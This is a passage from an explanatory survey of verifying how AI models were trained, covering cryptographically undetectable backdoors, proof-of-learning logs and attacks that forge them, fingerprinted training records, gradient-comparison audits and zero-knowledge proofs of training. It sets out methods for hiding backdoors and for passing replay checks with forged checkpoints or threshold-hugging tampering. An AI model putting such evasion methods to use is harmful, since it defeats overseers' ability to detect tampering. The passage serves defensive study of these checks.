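Other researchers have tried to cover more kinds of model, but their results need stronger assumptions or give weaker guarantees. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell it from the rewritten form of any other program with the same size and behavior. It can therefore hide the signature check that an inspector might otherwise spot. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that such obfuscation is possible, but it remains far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models in this construction must contain obfuscated programs, and an ordinary trainer would have no reason to deliver such a model.

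Two papers from May 2026 deal with already trained image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, as the 2022 ReLU construction did, but is not limited to one layer of random weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* hides its backdoor in a classifier's internal representation of images. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this backdoor withstood several defences in experiments.

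| Construction | What the inspector sees | Basis of the claim | Models | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (2022) | Answers only | Secure signatures exist | Any classifier with room in its inputs | Simple in principle |
| Random features (2022) | All weights | Lattice problems or sparse principal component analysis are hard | One random layer and a trained sum | Cosine version built with ordinary software |
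| Hidden vector (2026) | All weights | Proof for hiding, lattice problems for the owner's power | Many layers, three constraints | Small demonstration |
| Obfuscation (2024) | All weights | Obfuscation is possible | Networks that contain obfuscated programs | Far too slow |
| Image classifiers (2026) | All weights | Sparse principal component analysis is hard, or experiments | Classifiers already trained | Tested on image classifiers |

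### When a defender can win

All these results concern an inspector who has to judge a model before any trigger arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to look at the model and one particular input and decide whether that input is a trigger. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model f from some class and a population of inputs.
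2. Chance picks the trigger from that population.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must answer differently from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose both models after seeing the trigger, it could make f the odd one and present removing a backdoor as inserting one. The defender could not then tell the two cases apart.

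With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − d × ε, up to a constant factor, where d is the VC dimension of the class (a measure of its flexibility that also determines how many examples learning takes). If d × ε is large, the defender can do no better than a coin toss. Otherwise, it can run the suspect model on a random sample of inputs, learn a new rule from the answers, and apply that rule to the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the new rules disagree with the model.

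Suppose d is 1,000, the backdoor affects one input in 100 million, and each sample has 100,000 inputs. A new rule is then wrong at most about 1% of the time, and only one sample in 1,000 contains an input that the backdoor affects. The rarity that hides the backdoor from random tests also keeps it out of nearly all the samples, so the new rules learn the honest behaviour.

The difficulty for large networks is the amount of computation, since the defender would have to learn new models repeatedly to check a single input. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for every class of models that can be learned efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the check takes only as long as running the tree once. But if obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. Because neural networks can imitate any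 such program, no efficient defence would work for all networks either. One might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

### What follows for certificates and language models

The 2022 results make it hard to certify finished weights as robust, meaning that no small change to an input can produce a wrong answer. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and a trainer has an undetectable backdoor for it. The trainer can then deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from these, but that has a nearby adversarial example for every input. An efficient certifier that passes 99% of the robust classifiers will also pass practically 99% of the backdoored ones, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. For the same reason, a certifier that rejects nearly all the backdoored classifiers must reject nearly all the robust ones.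 Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a certificate could instead cover the training, as long as it also covers the random numbers used in it.

For language models, the signature construction matters most to deployers that buy access to a model without receiving the weights. A chat message can easily hold a signature, since 512 bits are 128 hexadecimal characters. If the provider has built in a signature check, no amount of testing with messages will find it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes an earlier construction that puts cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. Even someone who can read those weights cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, although they may be able to tell that the model is unusual.

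It is less certain whether a backdoor in an ordinary language model can be undetectable to a bank that has the weights. Training changes all the model's layers, including the table of numbers for each token, so the theorems about frozen random layers do not apply. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed looking for backdoors that a trainer plants in the random starting weights and that survive all later training. A proof that such backdoors exist for language models would extend the problem to the weights that most deployers download.

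## Can training be checked by re-running parts of it?

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested certifying the training rather than the finished weights. The simplest way is to repeat the training and compare the results. The bank can repeat the loan classifier's training on a laptop if the contractor hands over its program and settings. For an 8-billion-parameter language model, the same check would take an eight-chip server more than a decade. A verifier can avoid most of this work by repeating only a sample of the training steps, but then the trainer has to record the weights during training.

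### What the trainer records

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a log for this purpose. They had two uses in mind: settling who owns a model that someone may have stolen, and checking training that an outside party carried out. The log has four parts, shown here for the step in which the loan classifier learned from a borrower who defaulted:

| Part of the log | Entry for one step |
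|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Before: 0.04, −0.10, 0.02, −0.5. After: 0.0361, −0.1013, 0.0177, −0.5001 |
| Which training examples the step used | Record 4,817 |
| Hash of those examples | e83a10 |
| Settings | Logistic regression, step size 0.0001 |

The bank loads the first set of weights, looks up record 4,817 and makes the correction itself. If it also gets 0.0361 for the income weight, the step is genuine. If the contractor had secretly changed the borrower's outcome to "repaid", the error would have been −0.35 instead of 0.65, and the logged income weight would be 0.0421.

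A trainer of a large model cannot save the weights after every step. With 4 million tokens per step, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.75 million steps. Saving 16 gigabytes of weights every 1,000 steps takes 60 terabytes. Most trainers use an optimizer (the rule that turns errors into corrections) that keeps running averages of past corrections. The verifier needs these averages too, and saving them can multiply the storage several times.

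Jia and colleagues' verifier works as follows:

1. Check the starting weights. If they are random, a statistical test shows whether the values in each layer fit the distribution the trainer named. If training started from another model, that model needs its own log, and so on back to a random start.
2. Measure the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and select the few largest changes in every pass through the data.
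3. Replay the steps between the selected checkpoints, using the logged examples and settings.
4. Accept the log if every result is within a tolerance δ of the logged weights.

The verifier selects the largest changes because honest training normally changes the weights in small steps. A forger who joins two unrelated sequences of checkpoints, or moves too quickly towards weights they already have, will probably leave a large jump.

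The tolerance δ is needed because chips round differently, and the differences build up with each training step. The verifier sets δ above the largest difference that honest replays produce and well below the distance between two models trained separately on the same data.

### Forged logs that pass

To hide a backdoor it has trained into a language model, the contractor needs a training log that ends in exactly those weights but mentions only harmless data. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log would take at least as much computation as training honestly, because nobody knows an efficient way to run training backwards from the final weights.

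Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, avoided running anything backwards. They invented the checkpoints and then adjusted the data to fit:

1. Draw random starting weights from the right distribution, then rearrange them to resemble the final weights. The largest random number takes the place of the largest final weight, the second largest takes the place of the second, and so on. The statistical test doesn't notice because it covers only the values, not their positions.
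2. Invent a series of checkpoints leading from the start to the final weights, each less than δ from the next.
3. Alter the training examples slightly so that training on them hardly changes the weights.

Suppose a weight has to get from 0 to −0.10 and the tolerance δ is 0.012. The forger writes down 0, −0.01, −0.02 and so on. When the verifier replays the steps after −0.04, the altered examples leave the weight at −0.04. The log has −0.05, but the gap of 0.01 is less than δ. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the forged logs had smaller replay errors than honest ones and took fewer resources to produce.

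In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) objected that this attack depended on settings the forger should not control. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had allowed a 10% difference after replays of 100 steps. When Fang and colleagues reduced these to 1% and 10 steps, the attack stopped working.

Researchers then found attacks that need less computation and work across different settings. One weakness is the rule for selecting which steps to replay. A forger who knows that the verifier replays the five largest changes in each pass can include five large genuine changes and keep all the false ones smaller, so the verifier replays only genuine steps.

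The tolerance is harder to fix. To choose it well, the verifier would need to know how rounding errors develop during training, and Fang and colleagues point out that nobody has a precise model of this. There is also no proof that a forger who already has the final weights must do as much work as an honest trainer. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust version of proof-of-learning requires a better theory of how neural networks train. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem.

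Zhang and colleagues' attack works only if the attacker can alter training examples. A deployer that supplies the training data can therefore block it by hashing the data before training starts and then comparing the hashes.

### How likely is a random replay to catch a false step?

The verifier can stop a forger from steering the selection by choosing steps at random after the trainer has fixed the log. The trainer fixes it by publishing a hash, for example. Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, independently of the others, and recognises any false step it replays. It misses one false step with probability 1 − p and all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

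probability of catching the trainer = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| False steps | Replaying 1% of steps | Replaying 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

The formula does not include the total number of steps, so a verifier that replays 1% of a run has a 99.3% chance of catching at least one of 500 false steps whether the run has 10,000 steps or 3.75 million. Replaying a small sample works well against a trainer that skips steps to save money, because the trainer must skip many steps to save much.

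Backdoors are harder to catch because they may need very little tampering. All 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would fit into a single step of 4 million tokens, although one step might not be enough for the model to learn from them. Someone who overwrites a few neurons, as in Microsoft's Lazarus attack, can also present the edit as one step. The verifier would have to replay 26% of the training to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false steps, and 95% of the training to have the same chance if there were only one.

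A trainer who wants to plant a backdoor would probably do it near the end of training, since later training on clean text tends to weaken a backdoor. The verifier can replay all of the last few thousand steps, but a trainer who expects this can tamper just before them.

The trainer must also get only one attempt. If it cheats in 100 steps and the verifier replays 1% of all steps, it escapes detection 37% of the time. A trainer that could secretly discard failed attempts would need fewer than three attempts on average to succeed.

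When a service fine-tunes a model on only 10 million tokens, the bank can replay every step instead of a sample, so the only remaining problem is rounding.

### Getting exactly the same numbers

If an honest replay gave the same weights on every machine, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. Researchers have tried two ways of making replays match.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer and the verifier both calculate with more digits than they need and round after intermediate calculations. Most differences between chips are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. For example, 0.12301 and 0.12302 both become 0.12. Rounding can fail when a number is close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer's chip gets 0.12499 and the verifier's gets 0.12501, the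 first rounds to 0.12 and the second to 0.13. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced training on three types of Nvidia chip. They tested an image classifier with 23 million parameters and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, both in full training and in fine-tuning. The models were small by current standards, and the method needs more computation for the extra precision and more storage for the record of rounding decisions.

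The other way is to make every machine add in the same order. In the earlier three-digit example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4, every machine would add from left to right and get 100. That is slightly less accurate than 101, but checking only requires the results to agree. *Verde* (2025) provides a software library called RepOps for reproducible calculations. A chip may run more slowly in a prescribed order, since chip makers tune the order for speed.

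### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* uses exact reproduction in a method called refereed delegation. The deployer gives the same training job to several trainers and needs only one of them to be honest. If they all return the same weights, the deployer accepts them. If two disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the training.

Suppose trainers A and B each saved a hash of their weights after every one of eight steps, and their final hashes differ. The referee proceeds by halving:

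1. It compares the hashes after step 4. They match, so the disagreement began later.
2. It compares the hashes after step 6. They differ, so it began in step 5 or 6.
3. It compares the hashes after step 5. They match, so A and B started step 6 with the same weights and ended it with different ones.

A step in a neural network consists of many operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee searches through these in the same way until it finds one operation for which A and B agree on the input but not on the output, then performs that operation itself. For 3.75 million steps, the referee needs at most 22 comparisons to find the disputed step. If that step has 10,000 operations, it needs at most 14 more to find the disputed operation.

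Unlike random replay, this method catches a single false step with certainty, as long as one trainer is honest. The deployer has to buy the training at least twice and find trainers who won't collude or make the same mistake. *Verde* warns against using two trainers that rent the same data centre. Trainers also need payment for taking part in disputes. Some developers want to run the referee as a program on a blockchain, but this remains future work because Ethereum's standard environment for such programs does not support numbers with decimal fractions.

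### Training Witnesses: a fingerprint at every step

Saving complete checkpoints takes a lot of storage, but saving them less often makes each replay cover more steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace most checkpoints with short fingerprints. They aim to let researchers prove how they trained a model, so that readers of a paper do not have to repeat the work.

A recording program runs beside the training program on the trainer's own machines. For every step, it does the following:

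1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the training data before the step.
2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state after the step.
3. It hashes these records together with secret material and uses the result as a random number to decide, with a probability of 1%, whether to replay the step. The trainer has already fixed the records and can't know in advance which steps the program will replay.
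4. If it replays the step, it compares the fingerprint of the resulting weights, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with those from the original step.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one with a hash. Each signing key works for only one record.

The finished chain of records is a certificate that anyone can check. A verifier needs one processor core and a small, constant amount of memory, and does not have to repeat any training. The verifier also checks that the weights at the end of each step match those at the start of the next, so the trainer cannot edit them in between without being detected.

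#### How the fingerprint works

Computing an ordinary hash of all the weights at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma first shrink each table of weights by multiplying its rows by a fixed set of random directions.

The loan classifier's three input weights are 0.04, −0.10 and 0.02, and the direction is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Multiplying each weight by the matching number in the direction gives 0.027, −0.067 and 0.007, which add up to a fingerprint of −0.033. If someone changes the loan weight from −0.10 to −0.01, the sum becomes 0.027 and the fingerprint no longer matches. To hide the change, the attacker would have to alter another weight, for example by lowering the income weight from 0.04 to −0.05.

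The more directions the fingerprint uses, the more weights an attacker has to alter to keep it intact. If a row has 4,096 weights and the fingerprint uses 410 directions, any change to the row that leaves the fingerprint intact must alter at least 411 weights. A check of one random weight is therefore more likely to hit an altered one.

The improvement is small in the worst case. In a model with 2 billion weights, a random check hits one of 411 altered weights about once in 5 million tries. Since the program replays only 1% of steps, the proven chance of catching such a change is about 1 in 500 million. The 1% chance of catching each false step in the formula above therefore holds only for changes that alter the fingerprint or the optimizer's state.

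Experiments suggest that harmful changes usually disturb the fingerprint. Liu and Sharma used an optimisation method to look for changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would alter its answers to chosen texts, preserve its other answers and leave the fingerprint intact. The fingerprint exposed every altered model they report, but a different attack might avoid detection.

#### Results and assumptions

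In tests on the 100-million-parameter model, Liu and Sharma secretly replaced, added or removed training text. By replaying 1% of the training steps, they detected the changes almost every time when the amount of changed text was in the range that earlier work had found sufficient to poison a model. The detection rates closely matched their theory.

For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two chips, training with recording took at most 1.19 times as long as normal and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Most of the extra time is spent copying the optimizer's state and writing the records. If the same overhead applied to Llama 3 8B, it would add about 250,000 processor hours to the original 1.3 million, but nobody has tested the system at that size.

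The certificate also contains fingerprints of every short passage in the training data. The bank could use them to check whether the data included its test questions, even if the trainer keeps the data secret. The fingerprints match only identical sequences of tokens, so the check would miss a reworded question.

All of this depends on the recording program, which runs on machines that the trainer controls. The fast version hides its keys in an obfuscated program, whose code is deliberately hard to understand. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program, extract its code or modify it without breaking the certificate. A trainer that could would be able to sign a false history. They gave the software to an AI agent running on the model Kimi K3 and told it to forge a certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional security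 audit, and a trainer with a valuable backdoor to hide could spend months trying. In their proofs, the alternative to obfuscation is a cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly, which is much slower.

### OVIG: comparing gradients

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tolerance but uses a measurement that leaves less room for cheating. The system is for customers who, like the bank, send a model out for fine-tuning.

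The customer publishes the starting model, the dataset, the order of the examples, the random seeds and all other settings. The trainer follows these instructions, saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps, and then publishes a hash of the whole series of checkpoints. After the hash is published, a public source of randomness determines which intervals a committee will replay. The committee decides by majority vote.

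For each chosen interval, a committee member starts from the checkpoint at the start of the interval and repeats the 2,000 steps. It then runs its own final weights and the trainer's on the same batch of examples and calculates the gradient for each, which is the list of corrections that training would make next, with one number per weight. The member compares the two lists number by number and sorts the differences by size. The median difference, the largest and several in between must all be below limits set in advance.

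A check on overall distance alone can miss a large change concentrated in a few numbers. Suppose honest replays differ by 0.002 in each of 1,000 numbers, so the overall distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is 0.063. A cheat who changes only one number, by 0.06, stays below that. But this change is 30 times the largest honest difference, so it exceeds the limit for the largest difference.

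To set the limits, someone runs a short stretch of honest training on different chips, records how far the gradients differ and multiplies the results by three. Su and colleagues used nine types of Nvidia chip and one from AMD. Even without the factor of three, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. Limits set on one dataset and applied to another rejected up to 1.1%, even with the factor included.

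#### Attacks on OVIG

Su and colleagues first tested four kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with lower precision, and changing some of the input. The committee's check caught the cheating whenever it replayed the affected interval. For single steps, the differences averaged 700 to 2 million times the limits, depending on the model and the method.

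The researchers then tested an attacker who knows OVIG's limits and stays just below them. At each training step, the attacker slightly alters the gradient to change the model's answer to a chosen input. The researchers picked 100 inputs for which the model's two best answers were nearly tied, which makes the attack easier. Without any check, the attack changed 86% of answers from the language model Qwen3-4B and all answers from two classifiers. When the attacker had to stay within OVIG's limits, the attack changed none.

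The comparison with proof-of-learning shows how much the choice of measurement matters. This table gives the attacker's success rate if the verifier compares the weights by a single overall distance:

| Steps in each replay | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

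With OVIG's measurement, the rate was 0% in every cell. An ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the attack. In a separate experiment, the attack changed all ten chosen answers of the image classifier, while its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

#### Cost and limits

Su and colleagues estimate that OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation for a million-step fine-tuning run in which five committee members replay 5% of the intervals. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from about 90 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. By their calculation, the method of recording rounding decisions would have 4.75 times OVIG's computing overhead and need more than 1,100 times as much storage. These figures are for training only 25 million of the model's weights. The tests did not include attacks that directly target the optimizer's state.

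Long intervals can make it easier for a trainer to avoid being caught. The 0% success rate applies only to intervals that the committee replays. If a trainer cheats in 500 consecutive steps, those steps can all fall within one interval, which the committee has only a 5% chance of replaying. A verifier that chose individual steps at random, as in *Training Witnesses*, would have a 99.3% chance of catching the same trainer while replaying only 1% of the steps.

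OVIG tries to compensate with money. The trainer pays a deposit, which it loses if the committee rejects its work. Let p be the chance of catching a cheat, η the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, S the computing cost that cheating saves, V any further value of cheating to the trainer, and R the price of the job. Cheating does not pay if:

deposit > (S + (1 − p) × V) / (p − η) − R

For the run above, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $493. This may be enough to stop a trainer from cutting corners. But if a backdoor in the bank's model is worth $1 million to the trainer, with p at 5% and η at 0.5%, the formula requires a deposit of about $21 million, which few fine-tuning services would agree to.

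### Checking the data by what the model remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a check that requires less computation than a replay. It uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to its latest training texts, which means that it predicts them unusually well for a while. Here are invented losses (lower is better) for a trainer who claims to have used text A between steps 900 and 1,000, and text B later:

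| | Checkpoint at step 900 | Checkpoint at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| Text B | 2.90 | 2.88 |

The drop in loss for text A supports the claim. If its loss had still been 2.88 at the second checkpoint, the trainer probably would not have used it between the two checkpoints. The verifier only has to run the saved checkpoints on some texts, so it does not have to correct the weights. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known against proof-of-learning.

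The check is much weaker against a trainer who uses all the declared texts and secretly adds others. The model has still memorised the declared texts, and the verifier does not know which other texts to try. When Liu and Sharma added undeclared text to the training data, this kind of check did not reliably detect it. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the attacker who pushed Qwen3-4B towards chosen answers succeeded 86% of the time under a memory check, the same rate as with no check. The bank could use this method to find out whether a trainer left out data it was paid to use, but not to rule out poisoning, because a backdoor usually involves adding data.

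### What even a perfect replay leaves open

Suppose the bank replays every step and gets exactly the weights the trainer delivered. It then knows that the declared data, settings and starting weights produce this model, but any of the three could still be bad.

**Poisoned data.** If the contractor lists its 1,000 false loan records as part of the training data, every step will match when replayed, so the check will not expose them. The bank can guard against false records by supplying the data itself or comparing the contractor's data with its own records. For a language model trained on web pages, the trainer may unknowingly declare a dataset that contains poisoned documents, and a replay will reproduce their effect.

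Fine-tuning is usually done honestly, but on a model that someone else trained. If that model already has a backdoor, a perfect record of the fine-tuning does not reveal it. Jia and colleagues would require a log for the starting model too, but the published models that most services start from do not come with one. Liu and Sharma make no claims about the starting model and assume that the verifier would notice hidden information by inspecting it. That assumption is hard to accept for a language model with billions of weights.

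Random starting weights also need a check. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor is hidden in random numbers that look correctly distributed, so a statistical test of their distribution would not detect it. Choi and colleagues include a way for the trainer to commit verifiably to a random seed, a short number that a standard program uses to generate all the others. The trainer then cannot pick the weights individually, although it could try many seeds before committing to one. The bank can prevent that by contributing part of the seed after the trainer has committed to the rest.

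**Secret data.** Replaying a step requires the examples used in it. Many trainers regard their data as a trade secret, and a bank may be legally unable to show its customers' records to a committee of outsiders. OVIG offers no privacy during an audit. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the trainer can publish only hashes at first and later reveal the examples for the selected steps. If the verifier replays a different 1% of the steps in each of three passes through the data, it sees about 3% of the examples. *Training Witnesses* keeps the data on the trainer's machines, but the bank then has to trust the obfuscated program that does the replaying. A zero-knowledge proof would let the trainer prove that it carried out the steps correctly without revealing the data.

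## Can cryptographic proofs or secure hardware vouch for the training?

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the statement is that the weights result from applying a stated procedure to data and starting weights that the trainer fixed beforehand. Suppose the contractor trains the loan classifier on records from several banks and isn't allowed to show one bank's records to another. It could still prove to each bank that it followed the agreed procedure. Secure hardware can provide similar evidence with much less computation, if the banks trust the company that made the processor.

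### Turning a training step into equations

The contractor and the bank would proceed like this:

1. The contractor publishes commitments to the loan records and the starting weights. A commitment works like a hash with random numbers mixed in, and fixes the data without revealing them.
2. The contractor trains the model and keeps the intermediate results.
3. It writes every step as equations that contain only additions and multiplications.
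4. It produces a proof that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations and match the commitments.
5. The bank checks the proof and confirms that the final weights in it are the ones it received.

The equations work with whole numbers (strictly speaking, with remainders after division by a very large prime), so the contractor multiplies the weights by 10,000. The step in which the classifier learned from a borrower who defaulted then looks like this:

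| Part of the step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Total | 60 × 400 + 20 × (−1,000) + 35 × 200 − 5,000 = 6,000 |
| Probability of repayment | 6,000 becomes 6,457 |
| Error | 6,457 − 0 = 6,457 |
| Correction to the income weight | 6,457 × 60 / 10,000 = 38.742, rounded to 39 |
| New income weight | 400 − 39 = 361, or 0.0361 |

Calculating the total, the error and the new weight takes only sums and products, which require little computation to prove. The rounding and the probability are harder to prove.

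To prove the rounding, the contractor supplies a remainder, here −2,580, so that 387,420 = 10,000 × 39 − 2,580. It must also prove that the remainder lies between −5,000 and 5,000. Otherwise it could claim a correction of 0 with a remainder of 387,420 and leave the weight unchanged. Such equations cannot express "less than", so the contractor shifts the remainder to make it positive, writes it in binary and proves for each digit b that b × (b − 1) = 0, which holds only for 0 and 1. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) scales its numbers by 65,536, or 2¹⁶, so each remainder has 16 such digits. One rounding can therefore need more equations than the multiplication before it.

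The probability formula contains an exponential, which is not a sum or product of its inputs. The usual solution is a table of all permitted inputs with their correct outputs. The contractor proves that the pair (6,000, 6,457) appears in this table. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the work of proving this grows with the number of look-ups and the size of the table.

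Some functions allow a shortcut. ReLU, a common function between the layers of a neural network, passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with 0. Sun and colleagues store each total as an absolute value a and a sign s, which is 1 for positive totals and 0 for negative ones. Then:

- total = a × (2s − 1)
- output = a × s
- correction passed back = correction received × s

If the total is −3, a is 3 and s is 0, so the equations give −3 for the total and 0 for the output. The contractor still has to prove that a is not negative and that s is 0 or 1, but it does not need a table.

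### Checking a long sum with a few numbers

The bank does not receive all these equations with their values. Most of the work in a large network consists of long sums of products, and a method called sumcheck reduces each sum to a single product. The total in the table above has four products, so two rounds are enough:

1. The contractor splits the sum into two halves, worth 4,000 and 2,000, and blends them with a variable t. The first input of one half is 60 and that of the other is 35, so the blended input is 60 − 25t, which is 60 when t = 0 and 35 when t = 1. It blends the other inputs and the weights in the same way, adds up the products and sends the result, g(t) = 81,000t² − 83,000t + 4,000.
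2. The bank checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4,000 + 2,000 = 6,000.
3. The bank picks a random t, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 484,000. Only two blended products remain, (−15) × (−200) and (−37) × (−13,000), and the contractor has to prove that they add up to 484,000.
4. The second round reduces these to one product. The contractor then uses its commitments to prove that the two numbers in this product are correct.

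If the contractor had claimed a total of 7,000, it would have had to send a different g(t). Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of t. Real systems choose t from a far larger range, in some cases more than 10⁷⁰ values, so a cheating contractor has practically no chance of escaping detection. A sum of a billion products takes only 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of products.

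In this simple version, the contractor's messages reveal something about the weights. Zero-knowledge versions hide the numbers and add almost no overhead, according to Sun and colleagues. The contractor can also replace the bank's random choices with hashes of its own earlier messages, whose values it cannot control. It can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

The bank's part is easy, but the contractor has to do far more work than in ordinary training. Xia and colleagues point out that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For a single fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, that takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

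### How large a model can a trainer prove?

A 2023 protocol by Sanjam Garg and colleagues proves the training of logistic regression, the method behind the loan classifier. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended such proofs to VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Each iteration trains on 16 images and takes 15 minutes to prove. One pass through 50,000 images would have 3,125 iterations and take about 33 days to prove. But the finished proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many iterations it covers.

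Sun and colleagues' system is much faster for a simpler network of about the same size. Because it stores signs and absolute values separately, the equations for one layer no longer have to wait for those of the next. The prover can stack similar equations from many layers and steps and prove them together. These are the times per step on one Nvidia A100 chip, with 64 images in each step:

| Steps proved together | Proving time per step | Checking time per step |
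|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer, no stacking | 49 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 1 | 6.2 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| 16 | 0.84 seconds | 0.84 seconds |
| 1,024 | 0.86 seconds | 0.19 seconds |

A pass through 50,000 images would take about 11 minutes to prove, but checking time grows with the length of the training. At 0.19 seconds per step, checking a million steps would take more than two days. Abbaszadeh and colleagues avoid this by merging the proofs of successive iterations, which adds work for the prover. The two systems also use different networks, so their times are not directly comparable.

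#### What a billion parameters would take

Liu and Sharma cite the figure of less than a second per update, but they consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical. A rough extrapolation supports their view. Suppose a trainer wants to prove that it trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, in 5,000 steps of 4 million tokens each. This model has 100 times as many parameters as Sun and colleagues' network.

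If proving time grows only with the number of parameters, proving a step takes 84 seconds and proving the whole run takes about five days on one chip. If it also grows with the number of examples, and a token counts as one example, each step takes 62,500 times as long and the whole run takes about 830 years, or ten months on a thousand chips in parallel. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3 8B, ordinary training of this model would take about nine days on one H100 chip.

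The first estimate is certainly too low. In Sun and colleagues' test, the number of images hardly affected the time, because the network had about 20 times as many weights as unit outputs to commit to. But in the language model, with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, even one output per unit makes 131 billion outputs per step, 131 times the number of weights. Both estimates also ignore the functions in language models that are harder to prove than ReLU. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that proving makes training about 500,000 times more expensive.

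Their paper raises another problem, which faster proofs would not solve. Existing systems prove calculations done with scaled whole numbers, but chips train large models with floating-point numbers and round in their own ways. Unless the trainer also uses whole numbers, the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer publish hashes of intermediate results during ordinary training and later prove randomly chosen operations exactly as the chip performed them. They estimate an overhead below 10% for the trainer and about three years to build a working prototype. Nobody has built the system yet, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems.

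#### Fine-tuning

The bank's fine-tuning job is a more realistic case. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, present proofs for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The system covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 chip for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. (Taotao Wang is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent measurement.)

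If each step covers 2,048 tokens, the bank's 10 million tokens make about 4,900 steps. Proving them all would take one chip one to two weeks, while the fine-tuning itself would take 10 to 20 minutes. The bank might accept that delay for a model it will use for years. But if it can get the data and settings, replaying every step takes much less computing. Neither the proof nor a replay covers the training of the original weights.

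### Proving the result instead of the steps

A trainer of a simple model can avoid proving every step. Logistic regression, with a small penalty on large weights, has one best set of weights for any given data. The gradient, or list of corrections, is zero at that point. Elsewhere, a standard inequality limits how far away the best weights can be:

distance to the best weights ≤ length of the gradient / μ, where μ is a number that grows with the penalty

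*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) describes a proof that the delivered weights are close to the best ones. If the gradient has a length of 0.00001 and μ is 0.01, for example, each delivered weight is within 0.001 of its best value. The contractor has to prove only one calculation over the loan records, however long it trained. It also gains nothing from choosing special starting weights, because the best weights do not depend on them. The method does not carry over to neural networks, where the gradient can be zero at many different sets of weights, including bad ones.

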